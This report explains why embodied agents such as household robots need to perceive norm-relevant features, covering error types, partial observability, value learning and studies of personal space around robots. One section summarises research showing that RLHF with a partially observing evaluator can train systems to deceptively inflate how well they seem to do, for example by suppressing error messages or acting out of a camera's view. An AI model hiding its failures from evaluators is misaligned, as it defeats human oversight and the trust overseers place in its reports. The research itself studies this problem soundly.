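# What Embodied Agents Must Perceive to Act on Human Norms

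## From seeing a scene to following a norm

An embodied agent is a system that senses and acts in a physical or simulated space, such as a robot, a self-driving car or a model steering a simulated body. Agents that work among people have to follow norms, which are shared expectations about how to behave in a situation, such as waiting your turn, asking before taking someone's things and not walking between two people who are talking. An agent needs to know these norms and have sensible priorities among them. It also needs to perceive the facts on which the norms depend, because even a robot with excellent priorities may walk between two people if it hasn't detected that they are talking.

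A household robot might have to carry a glass across a living room while two people stand talking in the middle, about a metre and a half apart. The shortest path runs between them, but most people would walk round. Terwilliger, Di Silvestri and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible walls*, tested this by sending 99 students on an errand that brought them back through an outdoor hallway. The hallway entrance had two women facing each other, two chairs facing each other at the same distance, or nothing. All 22 students who met the chairs walked between them, compared with six of the 51 who met the women.

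The gap was equally wide in both cases, so its width cannot explain the detour. Walkers were responding to a conversation, which they had to infer. In a further experiment on campus paths, the same researchers found that the odds of a passer-by cutting through fell to about a third when two actors looked at each other instead of at their phones, and to about half when they talked instead of standing silent. Standing five feet apart rather than ten reduced the odds far more. *F-Formation Detection* (Setti, Russell and colleagues, 2015), which addresses finding such groups in images, starts from Adam Kendon's definition of a conversational group as people who hold positions and orientations that give them equal, direct and exclusive access to the space between them. A camera does not record that space directly, so a robot has to infer it from where people stand and which way they face.

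### Six steps, four kinds of error

A norm has a structure that makes its dependence on perception easy to see. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) defines a norm as a triple of modality (obligation or prohibition), condition and action. For the living room it would read:

⟨prohibition; A and B are talking to each other; pass between A and B⟩

A norm-relevant feature is a fact about the scene that determines whether a norm applies or whether someone has broken it. Here, the features include that two people are present, that they are talking, and where the robot is relative to them.

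To cross the room acceptably, the robot must detect the people, measure their positions, recognize that their conversation matters for its route, know the norm, weigh it against the task, and drive the chosen route. It can fail at any of these steps.

A *perception error* is a failure to detect or correctly measure a norm-relevant feature. The robot might miss one of the two people because a lamp hides her from its camera, or detect both but place one a metre too far to the left, so that its detour runs through their conversation. People may make similar errors. Terwilliger and colleagues found that people looking at their phones had about twice the odds of walking between the actors, although it is unclear from this observation whether they overlooked the conversation or just took less care.

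In a *relevance error*, the agent detects a feature but does not treat it as bearing on what it should do. For example, a robot describes a room as containing "two people talking" but plans a route between them, as if they were two posts. *SafetyALFRED* (2026), a test of household hazards, includes cases that look like relevance errors. Some models saw a spoon inside a microwave and did not recognise the risk. Models also ignored hazards while carrying out a task, although they had identified the same hazards when asked about them. These cases are harder to classify because the models often left the hazard out of their description of the scene during the task, so they may not have detected it that time.

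A similar difficulty arises in driving. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes a driving model whose internal representation contains evidence of a hazard, but that evidence influences the planned speed too little, and much less than the car's own recent motion does. "Perceives" in the title means only that the hazard is recoverable from the representation. If a researcher can extract a fact that the model barely uses, one could reasonably say either that the model detected the fact or that it did not. Under the terms used here, this is a relevance error, but that is partly a choice of definition.

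A *value error* occurs when the agent recognises the feature and its relevance but lacks the norm or gives it the wrong weight. The robot detects the conversation and recognises that its route would interrupt it, but goes through to save four seconds. The right weight depends on the situation. The review *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation* gives the general guideline that robots should avoid cutting through groups, but allows for places where there is no way round, such as a narrow corridor. People's behaviour also varies with the situation. In the campus experiments, the odds of cutting through nearly tripled when another walker had done so in the previous five seconds.

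A robot can be taught a norm it lacks. In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), the humanoid robot Pepper asked a human partner, in each new context, which of its actions were obligatory, forbidden or permissible. Such instruction does not help a robot that mistakes one context for another, because it will then apply a correctly learned norm in the wrong context.

Finally, an *execution error* occurs when the agent chooses the right action but carries it out wrongly. The robot plans a wide arc around the two people, but a wheel slips on the rug and the robot ends up between them.

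These failures can all look the same to an observer. Good behaviour is ambiguous too, because the robot might go round the couple after mistaking them for a table. *SAVeS* (2026), a study of safety judgments from images, shows this with refusals. Given a scene with spilled coffee, two models identified the liquid and refused the task, while another refused for reasons with no basis in the picture. Adding a sticker with the word "DANGER" to a harmless scene was enough to produce a mistaken refusal. Counting refusals alone would have made some of these models seem more cautious than they were.

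Older classifications of robot failure are mostly more useful for studying how people react than for deciding what to repair. The 2023 survey *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (human-robot interaction) reports a scheme by Tian and Oviatt that separates social failures, which lower people's view of the robot's social competence, from performance failures, which are technical faults in doing the task. Under this scheme, a robot that drives between people who are talking commits a social failure, whether the fault was in its camera, its norms or its wheels.

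### Three kinds of norm-relevant feature

Some features that matter to norms are quantities, chiefly distance and speed. Norms about personal space, the area around a person that others should not enter without reason, even have approximate numbers. For example, *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* reports 0.45 metres for Edward Hall's "intimate zone". When a robot measures a quantity, one can ask how large its error must be before it breaks the norm. The robot also needs a suitable sensor. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has no sense of smell and so cannot detect spoiled milk before serving it.

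Other features exist only in comparison with an expectation. If a table set for four has three forks, there is no object for a detector to label "missing fork". The agent has to know what belongs on the table and notice the difference. Similarly, someone carrying plates to the kitchen one at a time is wasting effort only compared with an easier way of doing it. A running tap is partly such a case. The water is visible, but to recognise waste the agent must also notice that nobody is using it.

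The remaining features depend on social facts such as ownership, role and permission. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents simulated everyday tasks in which the acceptable action often depends on such facts. In one, the agent is a guest who wants something to drink, but the available drink belongs to someone else. In another, the agent is looking for a ball, which is in someone else's bedroom with the door open. A carton of juice looks the same whoever owns it, so even an agent with perfect eyesight needs other evidence, such as where the carton stands, what the host said earlier or a name on the label.

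A robot can measure the positions and orientations of the two people in the living room, but it must infer from them the social fact that the two are in conversation. The two chairs in the hallway were arranged in much the same way but had no such social meaning. A robot that keeps the correct distance from each person can therefore still interrupt a conversation by passing between the people having it.

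### Vision-language models and planners

In many current robots, a vision-language model (VLM) does much of the processing that turns camera images into a route. A VLM takes images or video and text as input and produces text. Given a view of the living room and the question "What is happening?", it might output "Two people are talking near the sofa." Training on very large datasets also gives it general knowledge, including a good deal about manners.

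A planner turns a goal and a description of the scene into a sequence of steps. Given "take the glass to the kitchen", it might produce: pick up the glass, go round the two people, enter the kitchen, put the glass on the counter. Many planners are VLMs. Planners do not usually control motors directly. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a common division in which a high-level planner sets subgoals and a low-level "action expert" turns each subgoal into movements. In its cooking example, the low-level instructions look like "move left 23 steps" and "close gripper".

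Google's recent systems follow this pattern. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) calls the model a "high-level brain" that interprets video, plans the steps of a task, and hands the motor work to a navigation program or to a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model in November 2026.

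Errors can be assigned only roughly to the parts of the system, with perception errors in the VLM, value errors in the planner and execution errors in the controller. Sinha and colleagues warn that mismatches between a planner and its controller can produce unsafe behaviour that neither would generate alone. Suppose the planner writes "go round the two people" but passes on only a destination and a map of solid obstacles. The map shows free floor between the couple, so the controller drives the robot through the gap. The planner applied the norm and the controller drove accurately, but the controller never received the instruction to go round the couple.

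### The empty crosswalk

Agents sometimes fail for reasons other than perception. *Towards End-to-End Embodied Decision Making via Multi-Modal Large Language Model* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced PCA-EVAL, an early test that scores perception, cognition and action separately. Each item gives an agent a picture, a question and a set of possible actions. The perception score measures whether the agent identified the key fact, the cognition score whether it reasoned correctly from that fact, and the action score whether it chose correctly.

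One driving scene shows an empty crosswalk. The agent was a version of ChatGPT that could not view images and relied on separate vision tools to describe them. It had correct information that the crosswalk was empty, and chose to keep its speed because there was no pedestrian to slow down for. Chen and colleagues hold that a driver should slow down at a crosswalk whether or not anyone is on it. They call the model's rationale logical but out of line with human values.

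The disagreement is over the norm's condition. In the paper, the duty to slow down begins when there is a crosswalk ahead, whereas ChatGPT's answer fits a norm that applies only when a pedestrian is on the crosswalk. Better pedestrian detection would not change the decision, so this looks like a fairly clear value error.

This is a single illustration, and the standard of correctness is the authors' own judgement, not a survey of drivers. The description "the crosswalk is empty" also leaves out much of the street. One reason to slow down is that someone may be about to step out from behind a parked van, and a model working from text has no independent view of the kerb. Chen and colleagues describe a related loss of information in another scene, where GPT-4 received the number of nearby cars from the tools but not their positions, and advised slowing down when there was no need.

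### What a robot should do and what it can do

In a broader scheme, Sinha and colleagues divide the risks of using robots for open-ended tasks into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors (people who misuse or attack the robot). Contextual hazards include the traditional physical ones, such as collisions and excessive force, and "semantic" ones that depend on what things mean, such as serving peanuts to someone with an allergy or leaving a blanket on a heater.

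They use "misalignment" to mean behaviour that violates the values of the people concerned or of society even though the user means no harm. The question is whether the robot *should* do something, not whether it *could*. The robot in the living room could pass between the two people if the gap is wide enough and it steers well, but better steering has no bearing on whether it should.

They then distinguish misalignment by where it appears. Reasoning misalignment is a fault in the plan or rationale. For example, a robot works out how to switch off a building's power outside scheduled maintenance, before it has moved. Action misalignment is a fault in the movement when the plan looks right, such as when a robot sets out to pick up a bag of chips and crushes them. Reasoning and action can also disagree, as when a robot states a considerate plan and does something else, or does the right thing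 for the wrong internal reasons.

These categories do not correspond one-to-one with the four errors. The crushed chips may come from an execution error or from a failure to sense how fragile the bag was. Reasoning misalignment has even more possible causes. A robot that plans to cut the power outside maintenance hours may have no access to the schedule, may have read it without connecting it to the task, or may have understood it but given it too little weight. The written plan could be identical in all three cases, but access to the maintenance calendar would fix only the first.

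## Arguments that perception limits norm-following

A robot without the maintenance calendar receives the same input on a scheduled maintenance day as on an ordinary working day, so it may cut the power at the wrong time even if it gives great weight to avoiding this.

If two situations produce the same observation but the norm requires a different action in each, any policy that takes only the observation as input will give the same action in both and err in at least one. Better values do not remove the error, because the robot still cannot tell the two situations apart.

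Engineers call the underlying condition partial observability, meaning that the agent's observations depend on the state of the world but do not fully reveal it. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, include this in their account of how robots learn from people. The robot's sensors produce one observation of the world's state, and the person's eyes and ears produce another. Both rely on everything they have observed so far. This narrows the argument a little, because the robot is unable to tell two situations apart only if they look alike over its entire record. A robot that heard voices from the living room a minute ago may have evidence that its camera does not currently provide.

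A robot can also lose information after its sensors have captured it. In Bobu and colleagues' account, the robot acts on a representation that keeps some aspects of the observation and drops others. If the representation is a map of solid obstacles, it can show two people talking and two people absorbed in their phones identically, although the camera images differ. The argument that perception limits norm-following applies at whichever stage the difference is lost.

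Partial observability does no harm where one action suits every possibility. A robot that cannot tell a chat from a quarrel can go round both. Where no single action suits them all, the best a robot can do is choose, for each observation *o*, the action *a* with the smallest expected loss. Its average loss is then

L* = Σₒ P(o) · minₐ Σₛ P(s | o) · L(s, a)

where L(s, a) is the loss from taking action *a* in situation *s*. This is the minimum expected loss, and no policy that uses only *o* can beat it. Choosing at random between two actions does not help either, because the average of two losses is never below the smaller one.

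### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented for illustration. Each time the robot crosses the living room, there is a 0.2 probability that the two people standing there are talking. Interrupting them has a loss of 10, and a needless detour has a loss of 1. Going around them when they are talking, or straight through when they are not, has no loss.

A robot that cannot detect conversations has to do the same thing every time. Going through has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, and going round has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. With the right weights, the robot goes round, and 0.8 is its minimum expected loss. If it also wrongly gives interruption a weight of 2 instead of 10, it calculates the expected loss of going through as only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. It therefore goes through, and its true expected loss is 2.0.

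| Weight on interruption | Detects conversations? | What the robot does | True average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (right) | No | Always goes round | 0.8 |
| 2 | No | Always goes through | 2.0 |
| 2 | Yes | Goes round when they are talking | 0 |
| 0 | No | Always goes through | 2.0 |
| 0 | Yes | Always goes through | 2.0 |

Perception's share of the 2.0 loss depends on which repair comes first. If an engineer repairs the values first, the loss falls to 0.8, and repairing perception then removes the rest, so perception's share is 40%. If the engineer repairs perception first, the loss falls to 0, so its share is 100%. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages the two shares to give 70%. That average is a convention and does not predict what either repair would achieve by itself.

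Repairing perception helps so much here because a weight of 2, though badly wrong, still ranks an interruption as worse than a detour. A robot that can detect the conversation needs only that ranking to choose the detour. If it cannot detect the conversation, it has to decide without knowing whether it will interrupt anyone, and it takes the detour only if the weight is above 4.

A robot that gives no weight to interruption, by contrast, has no reason to detour around a conversation. It goes through whether or not it has detected one, so better sensors would not change its behavior.

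Partial improvements in perception have less intuitive effects. Suppose a new sensor detects half of all conversations and never raises a false alarm. When it detects nothing, the robot with the right weights should still go round, because missed conversations would add 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 to its loss and the detours add only 0.8. Its behaviour and loss therefore stay the same, and would do so until the sensor detected more than 60% of conversations. The robot with a weight of 2 now avoids half its interruptions, which reduces its loss from 2.0 to 1.0.

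### Learning values from someone who missed something

The example takes the robot's weights as given. In practice, robots often learn them from people, and a gap in someone's perception can then produce a wrong weight.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, study a case where the human is the one who lacks a concept. They use inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers which rewards would make the behaviour sensible. Standard versions assume that the person understands the situation and acts more or less optimally in it. If someone who does not know about bike lanes stands in one, a program with that assumption may conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

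The remedy is to infer two things at once. A *construal* is the simplified version of a task that a person actually plans with, which may leave out details such as the bike lane. The standard method calculates P(R | ζ), the probability of a reward function R given the observed path ζ. Rane and colleagues instead calculate

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

where T̃ describes how the person thinks actions lead to outcomes and T, below, how they really do. The observer asks which combination of wishes and beliefs would best explain the path.

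The paper's theoretical result is a limit on how much worse a learner can do if it ignores construals:

performance gap ≤ γ · |R|ₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, |R|ₘₐₓ is the size of the largest reward or penalty, and the last term is the biggest mismatch between T and T̃ over all states and actions. The inequality comes from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which considers a more physical mismatch, such as a self-driving car learning from demonstrations on a car with different technical characteristics. Rane and colleagues apply it to a demonstrator who acts in the same world but misunderstands it.

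The theorem gives only an upper limit, and often a loose one. If a person in a maze where moves always succeed takes an open passage for a wall, the mismatch is 2, the largest possible, whether the person has overlooked one passage or twenty. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the inequality then allows a gap of 180 times the largest reward, but total rewards can never differ by more than 20 times that reward. So in such a case the theorem is consistent with serious harm but doesn't show that any occurs.

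The simulations give better evidence that perception can limit norm-following. Rane and colleagues describe Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through unlocked buildings. She does not realise they are unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. In the maze version, the buildings are blue blocks of three squares by three, some with light blue notches that a walker can pass through. The two goals are a pink square and a yellow square. Each simulated walker either understood notches or treated every block as solid, and preferred either pink or yellow. These combinations made four scenarios over three mazes.

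In the hard scenario, the walker prefers pink but does not understand notches. The walker can reach the pink goal without them in only one of the three mazes, so it goes to pink once and to yellow twice. The standard method confidently inferred that yellow was worth more, while the joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink. The joint method also did about as well as the standard method in cases where the walker understood notches.

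The researchers also showed the paths to 100 people and asked what each walker knew and wanted. In three scenarios, 98% or 99% identified the preferred goal, and in the hard one 70% did. Human judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the standard one, but these correlations rest on only four data points. The instructions also told participants that notches are hard to see and that some walkers might not be paying attention to them. People can evidently reason about what someone else has overlooked when they know what to look for. The joint method had the same advantage, because the researchers built the two possible construals into it. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple model would fail in a real setting, which has countless more features.

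A robot that learns norms by watching people could mistake a failure to notice something for not caring about it. If it assumed that the campus walkers who cut through a conversation while looking at their phones had all noticed the people talking, the robot would learn that interrupting matters less than it does.

An extension from 2025 asks whether an observer can recover what a person ignores from behaviour alone. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who plan with only some of the objects on the road. A simulated driver chooses the set of objects C to attend to by weighing how well the resulting plan would work against the number of objects in it:

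value of attending to C = value of the resulting plan − number of objects in C

The researchers also add personal biases, such as a habit of ignoring ice. In one small grid world, they simulated a driver with that habit and then tried to explain its behaviour as a liking for ice. The explanation fitted poorly: the original driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the best-fitting "ice lover" crossed the first, mostly avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

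This means that an unnoticed hazard does not always produce the same behaviour as an odd preference, so an observer can sometimes tell perception errors from value errors. However, Banerjee and colleagues chose the scenario to show this, and tried only a few kinds of preference. They then recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recorded real driving, using the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving for each. All of this behaviour was synthetic, and the method was given the drivers' true rewards in advance, whereas an observer of real people would have to infer both their rewards and their biases.

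### Features missing from the robot's reward

A robot may also fail to follow a norm because it doesn't represent the feature the norm depends on. Many robots that learn from people represent what people want as a weighted sum of features, such as the tilt of a cup or its height above the table. If the features don't include the cup's distance from a laptop, no choice of weights can express the wish to keep coffee away from the laptop.

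Worse, the robot may learn something false. Suppose a person pushing the arm away from the laptop also happens to raise the arm. A simple learner adjusts the weights of whichever features changed, so it concludes that the person wants the cup held higher. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), the robot learns less from corrections that its features explain badly. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the robot can judge this. It calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably trying to change something else.

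A cautious robot does less damage but still doesn't know which feature it is missing. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) therefore has the robot ask a person for "feature traces" when its confidence in its features drops below a threshold. For each trace, the person puts the arm where the missing feature is strongest, such as directly above the laptop, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. A small neural network uses several traces to learn a function that decreases steadily along each one. The robot adds this function to its list of features and uses it to interpret the original push.

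The researchers tried this on a real arm with six features. One was a proxemic rule to keep away from a person, and farther away in front than at the side. Another penalised passing between two objects. It was the hardest to learn, and even with extra labels from the teacher, the robot learned only its general shape. In three tasks with one feature missing, the method came closer to the true reward than a standard method that learned from full demonstrations, regardless of the amount of data. Twelve people also taught features in a simulator, and their results were much closer to an expert's than to chance. However, nearly all were young men, all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who is annoyed with a robot may not know which feature is missing, or may know only that the robot makes them uncomfortable.

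Bobu and colleagues mostly repaired what this report calls relevance errors. The robot already received the positions of its joints and of all objects in the scene, including the laptop, and had only to learn which of them mattered. If the laptop had been missing from its input, one trace starting above the laptop and another starting beside it would have looked like arbitrary movements through empty space, so the same-observation argument applies to learning as much as to acting.

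A learned feature can also fail in a new setting. Lourenço and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid a laptop with a vase on it. When the laptop moves and the vase stays, the robot has to work out which object the feature was about. If it learns a new feature after every such failure, its list of features grows without limit and fills with accidental correlations. Their method, tested on a simulated arm, uses the person's corrections to distinguish a missing feature from one that exists but has not generalised.

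Two papers address features whose importance demonstrations leave unclear. If no demonstration varies the distance to the laptop in an informative way, the robot cannot tell whether the distance is unimportant or the demonstrations failed to convey its importance. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot identifies such features, explains in plain language what it is unsure about and requests further demonstrations. People gave more informative demonstrations after these explanations than after no guidance or after only watching the robot. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses targeted questions about preferences for the same purpose, but assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features. These may come from a language model given a description of the task, which makes a longer list possible, but the robot still cannot ask about a consideration that is not on the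 list.

### An evaluator who sees only part of what happened

Even a robot with perfect perception can acquire the wrong values if the person judging it misses things. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and training favours what they prefer. In the paper's model, the AI system observes everything, while the evaluator sees only part of what happens and forms a belief about the rest. Training then rewards behaviour that looks good to the evaluator given that belief.

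Suppose a robot's owner rates it through a camera in the kitchen. The owner sees the robot deliver the glass but not its route through the living room. A quick delivery looks good, so training favours cutting between the guests.

Lang and colleagues consider a policy that makes the best impression on the evaluator without being truly optimal. They prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, such a policy must have at least one of two faults relative to a truly optimal policy that does not make the best impression. The first is deceptive inflation, in which the system scores better by making the evaluator overestimate it more than the optimal policy would. The second is overjustification, in which the system gives up real value to stop the evaluator from underestimating it. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the evaluator and does not require intention. In the household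 case, cutting through unseen is inflation, while overjustification might be a pointless detour past the kitchen camera with the glass held level.

Lang and colleagues' own examples concern software. In one, an agent can install a package normally or in a way that suppresses error messages. If the evaluator does not suspect suppression when no errors appear in the log, training produces an agent that hides its failures. In the other, a successful installation leaves no message, so an agent trained with a suspicious evaluator learns to print long logs that nobody wants to read. In simulations, agents switched between behaviours almost exactly where the theory predicted. Lang and colleagues also mention an embodied case from earlier work, in which evaluators misread the movements of a simulated robot hand.

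According to a second theorem, the trainer can only partly correct for what the evaluator cannot see. Even with unlimited comparisons and an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs, the feedback may fit several different sets of values. Suppose the owner in the kitchen thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a fast delivery involved an interruption. If an interruption is worth −10 and crossing an empty room is worth 0, the owner values a fast delivery at −2 on average. The average would also be −2 if both outcomes were worth −2, so the robot cannot tell from these ratings whether interrupting a conversation is worse than crossing an empty room.

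In four small settings, Lang and colleagues tested a learner that accounts for the evaluator's blind spots. It found the truly best policy in three of them, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. The feedback left the values ambiguous in the setting where the learner failed and in one where it succeeded, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. They also show that when no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about values, though nobody has written down those beliefs for a real evaluator.

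*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) counts unequal information between people and AI systems as a separate source of value misalignment from wrongly specified objectives. By this definition, the robot that cannot detect conversations and the robot with the half-sighted owner may both be misaligned. That seems reasonable if the question is whether a system serves people well. But someone repairing the robots still needs to distinguish the two failures, because the first robot needs a better sensor and the second needs better feedback.

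### Blum's subway passengers

Philosophers had made a similar argument about people. In a 1991 article, "Moral Perception and Particularity", Lawrence Blum describes John and Joan, who are sitting on a subway train while a woman with full shopping bags stands near them. Joan notices that the woman is uncomfortable, but John does not. John may hold all the right principles about helping people, but he doesn't apply them here because he hasn't noticed her discomfort.

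Blum criticizes moral philosophy for concentrating on rules, choice and impartial reasoning and neglecting the perception that has to come first. Good reasoning and strict standards may be useless to someone who does not see that a situation is a moral one, or who misperceives its character. He regards the difference between people who see a situation's moral features and people who miss them as one of the most important moral differences.

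This last claim suggests an objection to separating perception from values at all. If John regularly fails to notice that people need his seat, it is odd to say that he cares about them as much as Joan does and is merely worse at perceiving. Part of caring about people is being alert to them, so on this view his failure to notice is itself a defect in his values.

Iris Murdoch gives a harder case, which Ratajczyk (2023) discusses in *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension*. A mother-in-law, M, thinks her son's wife, D, vulgar and juvenile. M suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, reconsiders, and comes to see D as refreshingly simple and delightfully youthful. D has not changed, and may even be dead. Ratajczyk follows Christopher Cordner in holding that M has not registered any more details than before, but has changed her orientation to D. Similarly, in *Nietzsche and Murdoch on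 the Moral Significance of Perceptual Experience*, Katsafanas attributes to both philosophers the view that two people who attend to the same things can have different experiences, depending on their concepts. On these views, no sensor would have helped M. But her perception may not have changed at all. *Moral Perception Beyond Supervenience* considers whether the talk of vision here is only a metaphor. If it is, M revised a judgement and the division survives.

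For robots the objection has a precise version, because perceiving something often involves a loss. Suppose the robot in the living room can find out whether the two people are talking by stopping to listen, which loses it 0.6. A robot with the right weights expects to lose 0.8 if it does not listen, so it stops. A robot that gives interruption a weight of 2 expects to lose only 0.4, so it drives on, and in fact loses 2.0. Both robots have the same microphone, but the second misses conversations because it gives interruption too little weight. Correcting the weight would also correct its perception. Banerjee and colleagues' model of attention has the same feature, since a driver who did not mind hitting parked cars would have little reason to attend to them.

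One test is to tell John about the woman. If he gets up at once, he seems to have had the value and lacked only the fact. If he shrugs, he lacked the value. Researchers can test a robot the same way by stating the missing fact in its input. But the robot that would not stop to listen also passes this test, because it goes round once it is given the fact. The test shows that the fact was enough to change the robot's behaviour, but not why the robot lacked the fact or whether it would look for it next time.

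### Frequencies

None of these arguments establishes how often each kind of error occurs. The probability of 0.2 in the living room was an assumption, and the conclusions are sensitive to it. If only one crossing in twenty met a conversation, going through would lose 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and going round 0.95. A robot that could not detect conversations would then go through with either the right weight or a weight of 2. Correcting the weight alone would change nothing, and the error would be attributed entirely to perception, whichever was repaired first. Two robots with identical sensors and values could therefore need different repairs if one worked in a busy hospital corridor and the other in a quiet flat.

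## Experiments on the distance people want from robots

Most of the numbers attached to personal space go back to the anthropologist Edward Hall, who in the 1960s introduced the term proxemics for the study of the distances people keep from one another and what those distances mean. Hall divided the space around a person into four zones, which Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2021) give as follows in *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*:

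| Zone | Distance | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Up to 0.45 m | Embracing, whispering |
| Personal | 0.45 to 1.2 m | Interactions at arm's length |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.5 m | Most conversations |
| Public | Beyond 3.5 m | Public speaking |

Papers that cite Hall differ on where the social zone ends. *Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers* (Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.05 metres, and *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) gives 2.1 metres. Their figures for the inner boundaries, which matter more to a robot moving among people, agree to within two centimetres.

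Hall based the zones on observations and interviews, mostly with North Americans, and expected the distances to vary between cultures and individuals. He tied each zone to what people can sense of one another. In the intimate zone they can feel each other's heat and smell each other, but their view of each other is blurred. Across the social zone they rely on sight and hearing. These zones may not apply to a robot, which has no breath or body odour.

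### Preferences in 42 countries

Hall also distinguished "contact" cultures, whose members stand close and touch often, from "noncontact" cultures. The first group included the cultures of Latin America, southern Europe and the Arab world, and the second those of northern Europe, North America and Asia. Sorokowska and colleagues note that much of the support for his theory was anecdotal. In 2013 they gave 8,943 people in 42 countries a questionnaire that showed two human figures at either end of a scale from 0 to 220 centimetres. Participants imagined being one figure and marked how near the other could come for a comfortable conversation if it were a stranger, an acquaintance or someone close to them.

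Preferred distances differed significantly between countries, but the distance people wanted from strangers was a poor predictor of the distance they wanted from intimates. Romanians wanted the most distance from strangers of any nationality, yet they were among the most willing to stand near people they knew well, as MinnPost reported in *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017). Temperature predicted some of the variation. The researchers' model implies that people in a country that is 20°C warmer on average prefer to stand about 16 centimetres closer to strangers and 25 centimetres farther from intimates. Age and gender made a difference of only a few centimetres.

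Sorokowska and colleagues report average distances of 135.1 centimetres for strangers, 91.7 for acquaintances and 31.9 for close relationships. These figures would be a risky default for a robot. They match the intercepts of the statistical models, which are the predicted distances when age, temperature and every other predictor equal zero. Unless the researchers centred those predictors, the true averages could be quite different. The survey also recorded the distances people think they prefer, which may differ from the distances they keep.

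### Robots that approach and robots that pass

Researchers commonly measure the distance people want from a robot by having it approach until the participant stops it. The results vary widely. Neggers and colleagues describe studies in which about 40% of participants were comfortable with a robot in their intimate zone, perhaps because they did not regard it as a social being. In another study, older people stopped a small humanoid robot at 1.6 to 1.8 metres.

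Some of this variation comes from differences between people. Takayama and Pantofaru (2009), in *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, tested 30 people and found that those who had experience with pets or robots needed less space. When the robot's head pointed at the participant's face rather than their legs, women wanted more distance and men wanted less.

Jonathan Mumm and Bilge Mutlu found another interaction of this kind in 2011, using the humanoid robot Wakamaru. They made the robot either likeable or unpleasant, and had it either look at participants or away from them. People who disliked the robot stayed farther away when it looked at them, while people who liked it kept about the same distance either way. To predict how its gaze will affect the distance a person keeps, a robot would therefore need information about whether that person likes it.

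Neggers and colleagues studied robots that pass by people without interacting, as a cleaning robot would. Twenty people stood still while Pepper, a humanoid 1.2 metres tall, drove past them 24 times at 0.35 metres per second. It passed in front of them, behind them or to one side, at a distance of 50, 70 or 90 centimetres. Another 21 people did the same with a box-shaped warehouse vehicle, at 60, 80 or 100 centimetres. After each pass, participants rated their comfort from 1 to 7.

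People were more comfortable when the robot was farther away, and it made no difference whether it was on their left or right. They were less comfortable when it passed behind them than in front. Pepper's average comfort rating was 5.5 in front and 4.2 behind, and the vehicle's was 5.4 in front and 4.9 behind. Some participants explained that they could hear the robot and feel the floor vibrate but couldn't see where it was going.

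The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings:

C = 1 + a₀ · (1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²))

Here C is comfort, d is the passing distance in centimetres, a₀ sets how high comfort can rise and σ sets how much distance that takes. For Pepper, a₀ was 6.15 and σ was 41.5 when the robot passed in front of a person, compared with 3.92 and 35.7 when it passed behind. By these figures, a pass 70 centimetres behind someone is about as uncomfortable as a pass 52 centimetres in front. To keep people equally comfortable on every side, a robot therefore has to detect which way they are facing. However, the curve is unreliable beyond the tested distances. Behind a person, it never rises above 4.9, no matter how far away the robot is.

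These distances run from the centre of the robot to the centre of the person. Pepper is 48 centimetres wide and the participants' shoulders averaged about 42, so a pass at 50 centimetres to the side left a gap of about 5 centimetres. Other researchers measure from edge to edge, and a robot that measures one way but uses a threshold based on the other could be wrong by nearly half a metre.

Inconsistent reporting also makes the results hard to pool. In a note to the published data for their meta-analysis, *How much distance do humans keep towards robots?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) say they had to get some information by email and estimate some from the figures and text of the original articles. Even a reliable pooled average could not serve as a universal setting, because the studies used different robots, tasks and participants.

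### Outstretched arms, speed and knives

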